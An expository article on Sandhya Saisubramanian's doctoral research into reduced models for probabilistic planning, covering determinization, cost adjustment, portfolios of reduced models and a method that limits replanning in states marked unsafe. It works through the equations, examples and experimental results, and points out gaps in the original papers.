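# Sandhya Saisubramanian's doctoral work on reduced models and risk-aware planning

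## Planning with simplified models before 2017

Sandhya Saisubramanian is a computer scientist who works on automated planning and AI safety. According to Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian* page, she is an assistant professor there and received her doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2021. Her supervisor was Shlomo Zilberstein. She began her doctoral work with the question of how an agent can plan quickly with a simplified model of an uncertain world and still be prepared for what the model leaves out. In *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making*, a short 2019 outline of the thesis, she warned that less accurate models can give an overly optimistic picture of a problem, with catastrophic results in extreme cases.

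She had worked on risk at Singapore Management University before she came to Massachusetts. In *Risk Based Optimization for Improving Emergency Medical Systems*, Saisubramanian, Varakantham and Lau (2015) studied where to station ambulances. They minimised the response time that only a fixed share of calls would exceed, so that, for instance, no more than 10% of calls waited longer than eight minutes. They did not minimise the average because a good average can hide a few very late arrivals. On data from two Asian cities, their method improved on current practice and on the best earlier approach.

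### The stochastic shortest path problem

The doctoral papers start from the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a planning problem in which actions have uncertain outcomes and the agent wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. An SSP has six parts:

- $S$, a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation;
- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
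- $C(s,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $s_0$, the start state;
- $G$, the set of goal states, where the agent stays put and pays nothing more.

A solution is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Two quantities that refer to each other define the best one:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a \in A} Q^*(s,a)$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

$V^*(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of getting from $s$ to a goal, and is zero at a goal. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate cost plus the average of $V^*$ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal policy picks the action with the smallest $Q^*$ in every state. For the equations to have a sensible solution, some policy must reach a goal with certainty, and any policy that might never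 reach one must have infinite cost. Positive action costs ensure the second condition. If a problem has dead ends, which are states from which no goal is reachable, planners commonly cap the cost of every state at a high value to keep the sums finite.

*Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) gives an example in which an agent can take action A or action B, each at a cost of 1. After A, the remaining cost of reaching the goal is 10 with probability 0.9 or 100 with probability 0.1. After B, it is 5 or 95 with equal probability. The expected total cost is $Q^*(A) = 1 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20$ for A and $Q^*(B) = 1 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 95 = 51$ for B, so the agent should take A.

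This is trivial with two actions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world. Pineda (2019), in *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration*, a dissertation from the same laboratory, gives the example of a wildfire on a grid where each cell either burns or does not. A grid of $n$ cells has $2^n$ states, so a 10 by 10 grid has more than $10^{30}$. Heuristic search algorithms such as LAO\*, which Zilberstein developed with Eric Hansen, avoid some of the work by exploring only states that the agent could reach from the start. Even so, an optimal algorithm must find an action for every state that the optimal policy might visit, and in the worst case that is a large part of the whole space. Even deciding whether a plan exists for a problem written in compact form is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time required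 can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

### Dropping outcomes

One way out is to make the world simpler than it is. The full model contains every possible outcome of every action, and a reduced model keeps only some of them. Write $\theta(s,a)$ for the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$. A reduced model keeps a non-empty subset $\theta'(s,a) \subseteq \theta(s,a)$ and rescales the probabilities of what remains so that they again sum to one:

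$$T'(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'' \in \theta'(s,a)} T(s,a,s'')} \quad \text{if } s' \in \theta'(s,a), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If an action has outcomes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model drops the last outcome, the other two probabilities rise to 2/3 and 1/3. The planner then solves the same equations with $T'$ in place of $T$. Fewer outcomes mean fewer reachable states, so there is less to compute.

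The extreme case is determinization, which keeps only one outcome per action. This turns the problem into an ordinary search for a sequence of steps, for which very fast algorithms exist. The outcome kept is usually the most probable one, which gives the most-likely-outcome determinization (MLOD). Because the other outcomes can still occur in the real world, the agent will eventually reach a state for which its plan has no action. It then computes a new plan from that state, which is called replanning.

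The planner FF-Replan made the approach popular, and Yoon, Fern and Givan gave the first technical description of it in *FF-Replan* (2007). Before execution begins, the program converts the whole problem into a deterministic one. It passes this to FF, an efficient deterministic planner, and follows the resulting plan until it reaches an unexpected state. Then it calls FF again from that state, using the same determinization. The version that won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004 used the most-likely-outcome rule.

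FF-Replan's win surprised the field because it ignored probabilities, while most other entries reasoned about them, as the competition was designed to require. Yoon and colleagues called their own planner a strawman. They attributed the win partly to the speed of deterministic planners and partly to the competition's problems. In several domains, a robot stacks blocks or a truck delivers boxes, and a failed action wastes some time but does no lasting damage. The intended outcome is also the most likely one. An agent that ignores possible failures when planning and tries again when they happen does well in these domains, while a more careful planner may run out of time before it finds a plan.

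FF-Replan did much worse in other domains. In a travel domain, each journey ends with an action that has a very small chance of success, so the agent must repeat it until it works. The action's most likely outcome is that nothing happens. The goal is unreachable in a model that includes only that outcome, and Yoon and colleagues report that FF-Replan succeeded in none of 30 trials. A driving domain has two routes, only one of which has spare tyres along it. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end, but the determinized model contained no flat tyres. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, whereas another entrant reached it in all 30.

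Yoon and colleagues also tested a version that turns every outcome into a separate action, which lets the planner pick the outcome it wants. This version solved all 30 trials of the travel problem but did no better on the tyre problem, because it assumes it can avoid punctures and so never plans for one.

The two-action example shows how large the error can be even without dead ends. Suppose a determinization keeps A's likely outcome and B's low-cost outcome. A then appears to cost 11 and B appears to cost 6, so the agent picks B. But B's real expected cost is 51, while A's is 20.

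### Between one outcome and all of them

Luis Pineda, then a doctoral student of Zilberstein's, treated determinization as one extreme in a range of reduced models. Pineda and Zilberstein divided each action's outcomes into primary outcomes, which the planner always considers, and exceptional outcomes, which it considers only a limited number of times. Each reduced model has two parameters: $l$, the maximum number of primary outcomes per action, and $k$, the maximum number of exceptional outcomes the plan covers in any one course of events. Determinization is the case $l=1$, $k=0$.

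The mechanism is a counter attached to each state. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019), the counter starts at $k$. While it is above zero, the planner uses the full model with the original probabilities, and each exception lowers the counter by one. When it reaches zero, only primary outcomes remain possible, and the planner rescales their probabilities. Every state now exists in $k+1$ copies, but the number of states the agent can reach in the model may still shrink enormously, which is what matters for an algorithm like LAO\*. Pineda and Zilberstein thank Saisubramanian in the acknowledgements for comments on earlier drafts.

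In the full model, a course of ten actions with three possible outcomes each has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of outcomes. Determinization leaves one. Allowing one primary outcome per action and at most one exception leaves 21 sequences, one with no exceptions and 20 in which one of the ten actions has one of its two exceptional outcomes. Allowing a second exception brings the total to 201. Different sequences often end in the same state, so planning time does not follow these counts exactly, but they explain why planning for one or two exceptions can take little computation.

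Pineda and Zilberstein tested the idea on the racetrack problem, a standard benchmark in which a car must reach the finish in as few moves as possible. In the 2019 experiments, the car failed to accelerate with probability 0.1 and could also accelerate in slightly the wrong direction. The track had 34,897 states and three alternative goals. The table compares several reductions with LAO\* on the full model, and its ranges cover the three goals.

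| Primary outcomes ($l$) | Exceptions ($k$) | Expected cost above the optimum | Planning time relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MLOD) | 0 | 19–35% | under 0.02% |
| 2 | 0 | 14–29% | 0.02–0.12% |
| 1 | 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 1 | 3 | under 1% | 48–119% |

Most of the benefit comes with the first exception. With three exceptions, the planner was slower than LAO\* on the full model for one of the goals. Adding a primary outcome was less reliable, since it helped for two goals but made the policy slightly worse for the third. These results come from one benchmark, and the choice of outcomes to keep matters as well as their number. When Pineda and Zilberstein searched through every determinization of three other tracks, the best one still had a cost 9%, 28% and 49% above the optimum, with greater losses on larger tracks. The best reductions with two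 primary outcomes stayed less than 12% above the optimum.

To study which outcomes a model should keep, Pineda and Zilberstein returned to the flat-tyre problem, using a triangular road map where only some places have spares. In the 2014 experiments, a move left the tyre intact with probability 0.6, so the most-likely-outcome rule drops the puncture from the model. Over ten maps of increasing size, the car reached the goal under that rule in 60 of 100 trials on the smallest map, 15 on the next, and none from the fifth onward. Keeping only the puncture succeeded in all 100 trials on every map, because planning for a flat at every stop keeps the car on the road with spares. Keeping only the less likely outcome does not work in general either, since it does badly on the racetrack.

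Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, tried the possible determinizations of a domain on a small instance, kept the one that performed best in the original, probabilistic problem, and used it on larger instances. This method assumes that instances of a domain share a common structure. The assumption held in their benchmarks, most clearly in the triangular map, where the same choice is right at every size.

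All of these methods apply the same simplification in every state. FF-Replan fixes its determinization once, before the agent moves, though Yoon and colleagues had already suggested that adapting it might help. The Pineda and Zilberstein reductions choose primary outcomes for each action, regardless of the state. A model that leaves out slipping therefore does so both on an open straight and a metre from the wall, and any allowance for exceptions is the same wherever the agent begins. Saisubramanian first addressed this with portfolios of reduced models, which let the choice of simplification vary from state to state.

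The methods also assume that the agent can safely replan wherever its plan runs out. In the competition, the simulated world stood still while FF-Replan computed. Pineda and Zilberstein accounted for planning time. With $k \geq 1$, their agent still has one action left when its allowance is used up, and it computes the new plan while carrying out that action. If the planning takes longer than the action, execution waits. With $k=0$ there is no action left, so in the 2014 experiments the car had to brake to a halt, and they added the cost of braking to the total. The 2019 version includes a planner that avoids the wait by acting on its latest estimates, however rough. In all of these, an interruption only adds time or extra moves. A real car that stops to replan in the middle of a junction may be in danger, and Saisubramanian's work on unsafe replanning began with this problem.

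## Choosing the level of detail for each action, 2017 to 2019

### Charging a parked car

Saisubramanian's first doctoral paper on simplified models was about electric cars. In a vehicle-to-grid system, a car can sell electricity to the grid as well as buy it, so the owner saves money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2017) treated the timing of charging and selling as an SSP in *Optimizing Electric Vehicle Charging Through Determinization*, a workshop paper for the planning conference ICAPS. They chose determinization because prices change while the car is parked, so the planner has to decide quickly.

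Four variables describe each state:

- the battery's level of charge;
- the time;
- the current demand for electricity;
- the current price distribution.

The car can charge or discharge at any of three speeds, or stay idle. Charging and discharging have uncertain results, but idling does not. Charging costs money, and discharging has a negative cost because it earns money. The car reaches a goal if, when the owner leaves, it has at least the charge the owner asked for. A state is a dead end if the car can no longer reach that charge in the time left.

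In the experiments, the car stayed for two hours, with a decision every 15 minutes. Its battery and charging speeds were those of a Nissan Leaf, and a 15% penalty on costs accounted for energy lost in the battery. The simplest of four price models had equal buying and selling prices, known in advance, and produced a problem with 909 states. In the most realistic model, the selling price varied randomly, with four demand levels and two price distributions, which raised the number of states to 7,272.

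The 2017 paper treats the length of the car's stay as known. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) drops this assumption and adds a fifth variable for the departure time. Once the owner has announced a departure, this variable counts the steps left. A value of 3 means the owner has not announced one. The car may stay for up to eight hours, in half-hour steps. The owner announces a departure with probability 0.2 between the fourth and sixth hours, and with probability 0.05 at other times.

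The later version also uses real data, from four months of charging sessions on an American university campus in 2017. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein grouped the sessions by the car's charge on arrival and departure and picked 25 representative cases. Drivers at such stations unplug their cars once the battery reaches the desired level, which leaves little time for trading electricity. The researchers therefore took the charge levels from the data but assumed longer parking times than those recorded, as for a car left at work all day.

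### Charging for the outcomes a model ignores

An agent that ignores outcomes misjudges what its actions cost. The charging paper measures the error of a determinization by its loss, the largest gap between an action's true expected cost and its cost in the simplified model:

$$\text{loss} = \max_{s,a} \left| Q^*(s,a) - Q_d^*(s,a) \right|$$

Here $Q_d^*$ is the counterpart of $Q^*$ in the determinization. If the loss is zero, the simplified model ranks all actions correctly. Ordinary determinization changes where actions lead and leaves their immediate costs alone. Saisubramanian and her co-authors proposed changing the costs as well, so that each action's price includes the effect of the outcomes the model leaves out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, extended this from determinizations to all reduced models and named it cost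 adjustment. The new cost of an action is

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

The first term is the action's true expected cost. The sum is the average remaining cost over the outcomes that the reduced model keeps. Their difference is the cost the action needs in the reduced model for its total expected cost there to equal the true one.

Suppose action a costs 1 and leads to a state of value 2 with probability 0.8 or to a state of value 12 with probability 0.2. Its true expected cost is $1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 5$. Action b costs 2 and always leads to a state of value 2, so its expected cost is 4 and the agent should take b. MLOD drops a's bad outcome and scores a at $1 + 2 = 3$, so the agent wrongly picks a. Cost adjustment raises the cost of a to $5 - 2 = 3$ and leaves the cost of b at $4 - 2 = 2$. The reduced model still omits the state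 of value 12, but a now scores 5 and b scores 4, so the agent correctly picks b.

Both papers state that exact adjustment leads to optimal choices whenever the goal remains reachable in the simplified model. This condition is slightly too weak, because the goal must remain reachable through the optimal actions themselves. For example, suppose a robot can try a stiff door at a cost of 1, with a 0.4 chance of getting through to its goal, or take a detour that always works and costs 4. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. The door therefore has an expected cost of 2.5 and is the better choice. If the model keeps the successful outcome, the adjusted cost of trying the door is 2.5 and the planner chooses correctly. But MLOD keeps failure, the more likely outcome. The adjusted cost is then $2.5 - 2.5 = 0$, but the action changes nothing in the model.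 Only the detour reaches the goal, so the planner takes it at a cost of 4.

When the model keeps the successful outcome, the cost of an action that either succeeds or changes nothing is especially easy to adjust. If the action costs $C$ and fails with probability $p$, the agent needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average, so the adjusted cost is $C/(1-p)$. The charging paper tests this on a problem of stacking blocks, where an action costs 1 and fails with probability 0.25. The adjusted cost was 1.33 whichever block the robot picked up, so one value for the action was enough for the whole problem.

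In general, though, calculating the cost adjustment requires $Q^*$ and $V^*$, the solution of the full problem. A planner that already had this solution would not need a reduced model.

Adjusted costs can also be negative. If the two probabilities in the first example are swapped, action a leads to the state of value 12 with probability 0.8 and has an expected cost of $1 + 0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 2 = 11$. MLOD now drops the good outcome, and the adjusted cost is $11 - 12 = -1$. The adjusted cost is negative whenever the ignored outcome is better by enough to outweigh the action's own cost. It is non-negative if and only if $Q^*(s,a)$ is at least as large as the sum in the formula.

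Both papers warn that an agent could lower its total cost forever by going around a loop of negative costs. This cannot happen if the values are exact. In a determinization, the adjusted cost of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is at least $V^*(s) - V^*(s')$, because $Q^*(s,a)$ is never less than $V^*(s)$. These differences cancel around a loop, so the total cost is at least zero. This guarantee does not hold for estimated costs. The charging problem is safe in either case, because every action moves the clock forward and the car can never return to an earlier state.

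### Learning the adjustment from small problems

To avoid solving the full problem, Saisubramanian and her co-authors estimated the adjusted costs from features of the state, such as the charge level or the time. The method has four steps:

1. Create small sample problems by taking short random walks through the large one, or use small problems from the same domain.
2. Solve the samples exactly with LAO\*.
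3. Compute the correct cost adjustments for the samples from these solutions.
4. Learn a function $g$ that predicts an action's adjusted cost from the features $\vec f(s)$ of the state, so that $C'(s,a) = g(\vec f(s), a)$, and apply it to the large problem.

In the charging experiments, walks of four to eight steps were long enough in most cases. The planner needs to learn the function only once for each domain. The estimates depend on how well the samples represent the large problem. According to the charging paper, random samples may represent the large problem badly if it has unavoidable dead ends, in which case it is better to use smaller problems from the same domain.

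The experiments compared a determinization that used learned costs with plain MLOD and with a simple rule meant to imitate a cautious driver. The rule charges at full speed when the battery is below the required level and sells at medium speed when it is above. Each method ran 1,000 times on seven combinations of arrival and departure charge.

In the most realistic price model, the lowest possible expected cost for a car that arrived with 30% charge and needed 40% was 1.10. The average was 1.34 with learned costs, 1.77 with MLOD and 1.78 with the simple rule. A car that arrived with 80% and needed only 20% could have earned 4.76, but it earned 3.52 with learned costs, 3.30 with MLOD and 3.22 with the simple rule. Learned costs gave better results than the alternatives in both cases, but were 22% above the lowest possible cost in the first and 26% below the highest possible income in the second.

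The simple rule never missed the required charge, because it put charging before profit. In the same price model, the share of dead-end visits reached 20% with MLOD and 7% with learned costs. An owner who cares more about having enough charge to drive home than about the electricity bill might still prefer the simple rule.

These experiments tested the quality of decisions, not the speed of planning. Saisubramanian and her co-authors knew the best possible costs because even the largest problem was small enough to solve exactly. They did not report running times and assumed that replanning took negligible time.

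### Portfolios of reduced models

Cost adjustment corrects the cost of an action but leaves the missing outcomes out of the plan, so the agent still has to stop and replan if one of them occurs. The 2018 paper therefore combined cost adjustment with a way of restoring outcomes where they matter. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot moving through a building. A crude model may be good enough in an open area, but the robot may need the full model in a narrow corridor.

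The method begins with a set of at least two outcome selection principles, $Z = \{\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots, \rho_k\}$. Each principle is a rule for how many outcomes of an action to keep, and which ones. One rule might keep the most likely outcome, while another might keep the two that look best by a rough estimate of the remaining cost.

A model selector, written $\Phi$, then assigns one of these principles to every pair of a state and an action. The chosen principle determines the probabilities for that pair:

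$$T'(s,a,s') = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s,a,s')$$

The same action can therefore have one outcome in the open area and five in the corridor. The result is still an SSP, so any existing algorithm can solve it. Earlier reduced models are the special case in which the selector picks the same principle everywhere. A model selector varies the level of detail according to where the agent is and what it is about to do, while Pineda and Zilberstein's exception counter varies it according to how many exceptions have already occurred.

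The simplest useful version is the 0/1 reduced model, which keeps either one outcome of an action or all of them. For every SSP in which some policy is certain to reach the goal, some 0/1 reduced model also guarantees that the agent will reach it. This guarantee is weak because the full model, which keeps every outcome of every action, is itself a 0/1 reduced model. The guarantee therefore doesn't show how much detail a planner can safely drop.

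Finding a good selector is the hard part. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a worst-case time for a 0/1 reduced model of

$$O(|A|\,|S|^2\,\tau_{\max})$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest time needed to evaluate the candidate principles. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein sketch the proof. There are $|S||A|$ pairs of a state and an action. In the worst case, an action can lead to any state, so there are $|S|$ ways of keeping a single outcome and one way of keeping them all. That makes at most $|S|+1$ different options per pair, however many principles the portfolio contains, because principles that keep the same outcomes are interchangeable. Multiplying the number of pairs by the number of options gives the bound. In a general portfolio, a principle may keep any non-empty subset of the outcomes, and the number of options per pair can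 grow exponentially with the number of states.

For the charging problem with 7,272 states and seven actions, the bound is about 370 million evaluations. One pass of the standard SSP solution method, which updates every state's value once, also takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps in the worst case. An exhaustive search for the right level of detail could therefore take as long as solving the full problem.

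The bound also counts the options for each pair separately, but whether an outcome is worth keeping may depend on which outcomes the model keeps for other pairs. There are far more complete 0/1 models than options per pair, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein acknowledge that these combinations can make choosing a selector harder than solving the reduced model. In practice, a planner needs a quicker way to choose, and the 2018 paper suggests using heuristics or features of the state.

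Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the two ideas together on the sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes direction at random. They compared methods by how much planning time each saved, including replanning, and by how far its costs exceeded the optimum, averaged over 100 trials. In most of the problems, a 0/1 reduced model with learned costs came close to the optimum and kept the time savings. They also mention similar results in several other domains. Their three-page abstract does not explain how the selector chose which actions to model in full or which features the cost function used, so anyone trying to repeat the result would have to make both choices again.

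Saisubramanian and Zilberstein returned to the subject in *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models*, which Oregon State University lists among her papers for the 2019 robotics conference IROS.

### Keeping detail in states instead of outcomes

Others in Zilberstein's laboratory applied a similar idea to states. *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions* (2021), by Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, presents a method that merges states in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the general class of planning problems that includes SSPs. It cites the IROS paper as an example of abstraction over the outcomes of actions.

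An ordinary abstract MDP groups the original states and treats each group as one state. This makes it much smaller than the original, but it can hide details the agent needs. A partially abstract MDP merges most of the states but keeps the original ones in a few chosen groups. Its two extreme cases are the ordinary abstract MDP, where no group keeps its original states, and the original problem, where every group does.

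Before acting, the agent solves the fully abstract problem, which gives it a rough policy for every state. Each time it enters a new group, it expands that group and any others that seem important into individual states, solves the resulting problem and updates its policy for the group it is in. If planning takes too long, the agent can fall back on the rough policy. An agent that follows a determinization has no such fallback when it reaches a state outside its plan.

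Nashed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that photographs points of interest on Earth while the weather over them changes. The satellite can point its camera north or south, take a photograph or do nothing, and clearer weather gives better photographs. The original problems had between 288 and 110,592 states, and the abstract versions had 0.7% to 2.8% as many.

The results depended on the rule for opening up groups. The simplest rule opened only the group the satellite was in. A second also opened neighbouring groups that contained a point of interest, and a third extended further ahead to include groups on the way to such points. The second and third rules came close to the optimal reward on average. On large problems, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than solving the original problem, although Nashed and colleagues had to project the direct solution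 time for problems too large to solve directly.

A theoretical guarantee also sets a lower limit on the quality of the policy if the states within each group have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to other groups. Performance varied between experimental trials, and Nashed and colleagues suspect that each rule suits some arrangements of the points of interest better than others. The second and third rules also require knowing where those points are before planning begins.

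## Reducing the risk that simplification creates, 2018 to 2019

A portfolio of reduced models can include more detail in some states than in others, but the planner needs a quick way to choose which states get it. Saisubramanian chose to add detail near known hazards. Her first title to connect reduced models with safety was *Safe Reduced Models for Probabilistic Planning* (2018), which Oregon State University lists as a workshop paper with Zilberstein. In 2019 she built her thesis plan around known risks, and she and Zilberstein published a method for dealing with one of them.

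### Two meanings of risk

Saisubramanian presented the plan in 2019 at the doctoral consortium of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. She defined a risk-aware model as one that "fully accounts for a known set of risks in the environment", as far as they matter to the problem. Risk-aware decision making means deciding with such a model. Her framework, which she called adaptive modeling, would balance a model's simplicity against its risk awareness and keep the computation manageable. She meant it to cover several notions of risk.

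A full model that contains the known risks is risk-aware by this definition, but it may be too slow to solve. A reduced model can drop any number of harmless outcomes and still be risk-aware, but it no longer fully accounts for the risks if it drops even one outcome, however unlikely, that leads to a known hazard.

Elsewhere in research on decisions, risk often means how far the cost can rise above its average. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's *Tutorial on Risk-averse Decision Making and Control* (2017) covers two standard measures of it. Value at risk at the 90% level is the cost that at most one case in ten exceeds. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst tenth of cases. According to the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Learning and Decision Making* (2022), people use such measures to make conservative choices because they dislike risk and doubt their own assumptions. Saisubramanian's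 2015 study of ambulance response times belongs to this tradition.

A small example shows the difference between the two meanings. Suppose an action leads to a total cost of 1 with probability 0.95 and of 100 with probability 0.05. The average cost is 5.95, and the average over the worst tenth of cases is 50.5. A most-likely-outcome determinization (MLOD) keeps only the cost of 1, so both figures fall to 1 and even a very risk-averse planner would treat the action as safe. The full model restores the bad outcome, but an agent that minimises expected cost will still choose this action over a certain cost of 6. A risk-aware model in Saisubramanian's sense therefore includes hazards in what the planner considers, without making the planner averse to them.

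### Replanning as a side effect

The 2019 method addresses the risk that an agent will stop to replan in an unsafe place. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein published it at SafeAI, a workshop of the same AAAI conference. In one of their examples, a self-driving car misses a turn and has to work out a new route in the middle of an intersection. An agent with the full model never has to replan, so they treated the interruption as a "negative side effect" of simplification. They took the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others.

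For a reduced model $M'$, they define the set of negative side effects as

$$NSE(M') = \{\, s' \mid T(s,a,s') > 0 \,\wedge\, D(s') = \text{true} \,\wedge\, s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}$$

A state $s'$ belongs to the set if some action $a$ in some state $s$ can lead to it, the reduced model leaves it out of that action's outcomes, and a person has marked it as unsafe for replanning ($D(s')$ is true).

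The set describes the model, so it can include states that cause no trouble in practice. The agent may never take the action in question, or its plan may already cover $s'$ because the model reaches that state by another path. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore counted only the risky states that the agent entered without having an action to execute.

They also classified side effects by four properties.

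| Property | Possible values | Replanning in a risky state |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | reversible or irreversible | irreversible |
| Severity | significant or insignificant | depends on the state |
| Occurrence | avoidable or unavoidable | avoidable |
| Observability | fully or partially observable | fully observable |

Other researchers use the term much more broadly. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* counts any real-world change that a plan makes and that is not explicitly part of the goal. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the kitchen has a side effect in this sense, whichever model it used. Under the 2019 definition, the vase doesn't count, and an agent with the full model has no side effects, whatever damage it does.

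### Adding detail before the danger

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that using the full model in risky states does not solve the problem. In their example, a robot moves along a sidewalk beside a street. At each step, it slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Sliding is never the most likely outcome, so MLOD drops it at both speeds.

The slide into the street is an outcome of an action the robot takes on the sidewalk. If the planner restores all outcomes of the sidewalk actions, the street becomes reachable in the model and the finished policy includes a way out of it. If the planner adds detail only to the actions available in the street, the model still has no route there from the sidewalk. The planner then computes no action for the street, and a robot that slides there has to stop in traffic to plan. The street needs the extra detail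 only if an action taken there can lead to another risky state.

Restoring the outcome can also change what the robot does beforehand. Suppose a fast step costs 1, a slow step costs 2, and a slide adds $X$. MLOD leaves out the slide, so the robot always takes the fast step. With the slide in the model, the expected costs are $1 + 0.1X$ for the fast step and $2 + 0.02X$ for the slow one, so the slow step is better when $X$ is above 12.5. Below that value, the robot still takes the fast step and sometimes slides into the street, but its plan includes what to do there.

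Saisubramanian and Zilberstein considered charging the agent a penalty for replanning in risky states. They rejected this because it helps only if the agent searches through all the possible reduced models for one with a low penalty, which takes too long. They chose an approximate method with four steps:

1. A person supplies features that identify the states unsafe for replanning.
2. The program creates small sample problems by random walks and solves them, as in the method for learning adjusted costs.
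3. It uses the solutions and the features to estimate the probability of reaching a risky state.
4. It uses the full model in states where this probability meets a threshold, and a determinization everywhere else.

The result is a 0/1 reduced model. A lower threshold applies the full model to more states, so planning takes longer but the model omits fewer hazards. The estimates approach the true probabilities with more samples and longer walks.

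Robust FF, an older planner, also uses a threshold on reachability, but applies it to the plan. As Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe it, Robust FF extends its plan to more states until the total probability of leaving them during an execution falls below a set limit. Their own 2019 program estimates reachability before planning, to build the model, and applies its threshold to each state separately.

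### What the threshold lets through

The experiments used a threshold of 0.25. The sidewalk robot was not part of those experiments, but it can illustrate what this value means. If each step is independent, the probability of at least one slide in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.9^n$ at high speed and $1 - 0.98^n$ at low speed.

| Steps beside the street | High speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
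| 2 | 0.190 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.059 |
| 14 | 0.771 | 0.246 |
| 15 | 0.794 | 0.261 |

A fast robot passes the threshold after three steps and a slow one after fifteen. A fast robot that takes only two steps past the street stays below the threshold, so the planner would use MLOD and ignore the slide. Yet the robot has a nearly one in five chance of ending up in the street without a plan. Over ten such trips, the chance that this happens at least once is 88%.

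The number of steps the estimate covers therefore matters a great deal, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do not state it. In all three test domains, they combined the risk features with a one-step lookahead. If the estimate for the robot also covered only one step, neither speed would reach 0.25 and the method would leave the slide out of the model, however long the sidewalk was.

The threshold also does not depend on how severe a hazard is, even though severity is one of the four properties in the classification. The same value applies to a robot that might roll onto a lawn and to one that might roll onto a motorway. Any threshold above the probability of a known hazard can also produce a model that does not meet the thesis plan's definition, which requires a full account of the known risks.

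### Results in three domains

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared the 0/1 model with MLOD and with M02, which greedily selects two outcomes of every action. They used thirty samples to estimate reachability for the 0/1 model and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

The first domain was the charging problem with uncertain departure times, under four reward functions. The researchers treated a state as risky if the car could no longer reach the charge its owner wanted. The program estimated this risk from the time left before departure, whether it was a peak hour, and whether the battery held enough charge to sell.

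The second domain was a harder version of the usual racetrack problem. The car slipped with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.2 its acceleration changed at random by one unit. The risk features included whether the next state was a wall or a pothole and whether the car was moving away from the goal. In the third domain, the sailing problem, the features were the angle between the boat's course and the wind, and whether the boat was moving away from the goal.

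These choices define a state that is unsafe for replanning loosely. A parked car can compute a new plan without endangering anyone, and a boat that moves away from its goal loses time but may be safe. The experiments test whether the method prepares an agent for states that someone has marked as unsafe, but not whether it prevents accidents.

The table gives the number of side effects in nine of the sixteen problems. "RF" stands for the reward function. In the sailing problems, the number gives the grid size, and the letter shows whether the goal is in the opposite corner (C) or the middle (M).

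| Problem | 0/1 model | M02 | MLOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV-RF-1 | 0 | 7.16 | 12.91 |
| EV-RF-4 | 0 | 12.09 | 19.90 |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 0.20 | 0 | 20.80 |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 17.00 | 11.58 | 26.20 |
| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 28.00 |
| Sailing-20(C) | 0 | 30.26 | 51.4 |
| Sailing-40(C) | 9.88 | 15.98 | 13.51 |
| Sailing-20(M) | 0.12 | 14.82 | 50.09 |
| Sailing-40(M) | 1.11 | 33.15 | 9.59 |

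The 0/1 model had fewer side effects than MLOD in all sixteen problems. It had the fewest of the three methods in thirteen, tied with M02 in one, and had more than M02 on Racetrack-Square-3 and Racetrack-Ring-5. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that it did best overall in each domain, and the averages support this, though only narrowly on the racetrack. Over the six tracks, the average was 6.1 for the 0/1 model, 7.0 for M02 and 23.6 for MLOD. Over the six sailing problems, the averages were 4.1, 20.4 and 38.0, respectively. The paper gives no measure of spread, so a gap as small as the one on Racetrack-Ring-6 may be due to chance.

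The figure of 19.90 side effects in the charging results cannot be an average for one stay, because an eight-hour stay in half-hour steps allows only 16 decisions. The researchers aggregated the results over 25 cases, and the figures may be totals. A zero means that no car entered a risky state without a planned action, but some cars may still have left without enough charge.

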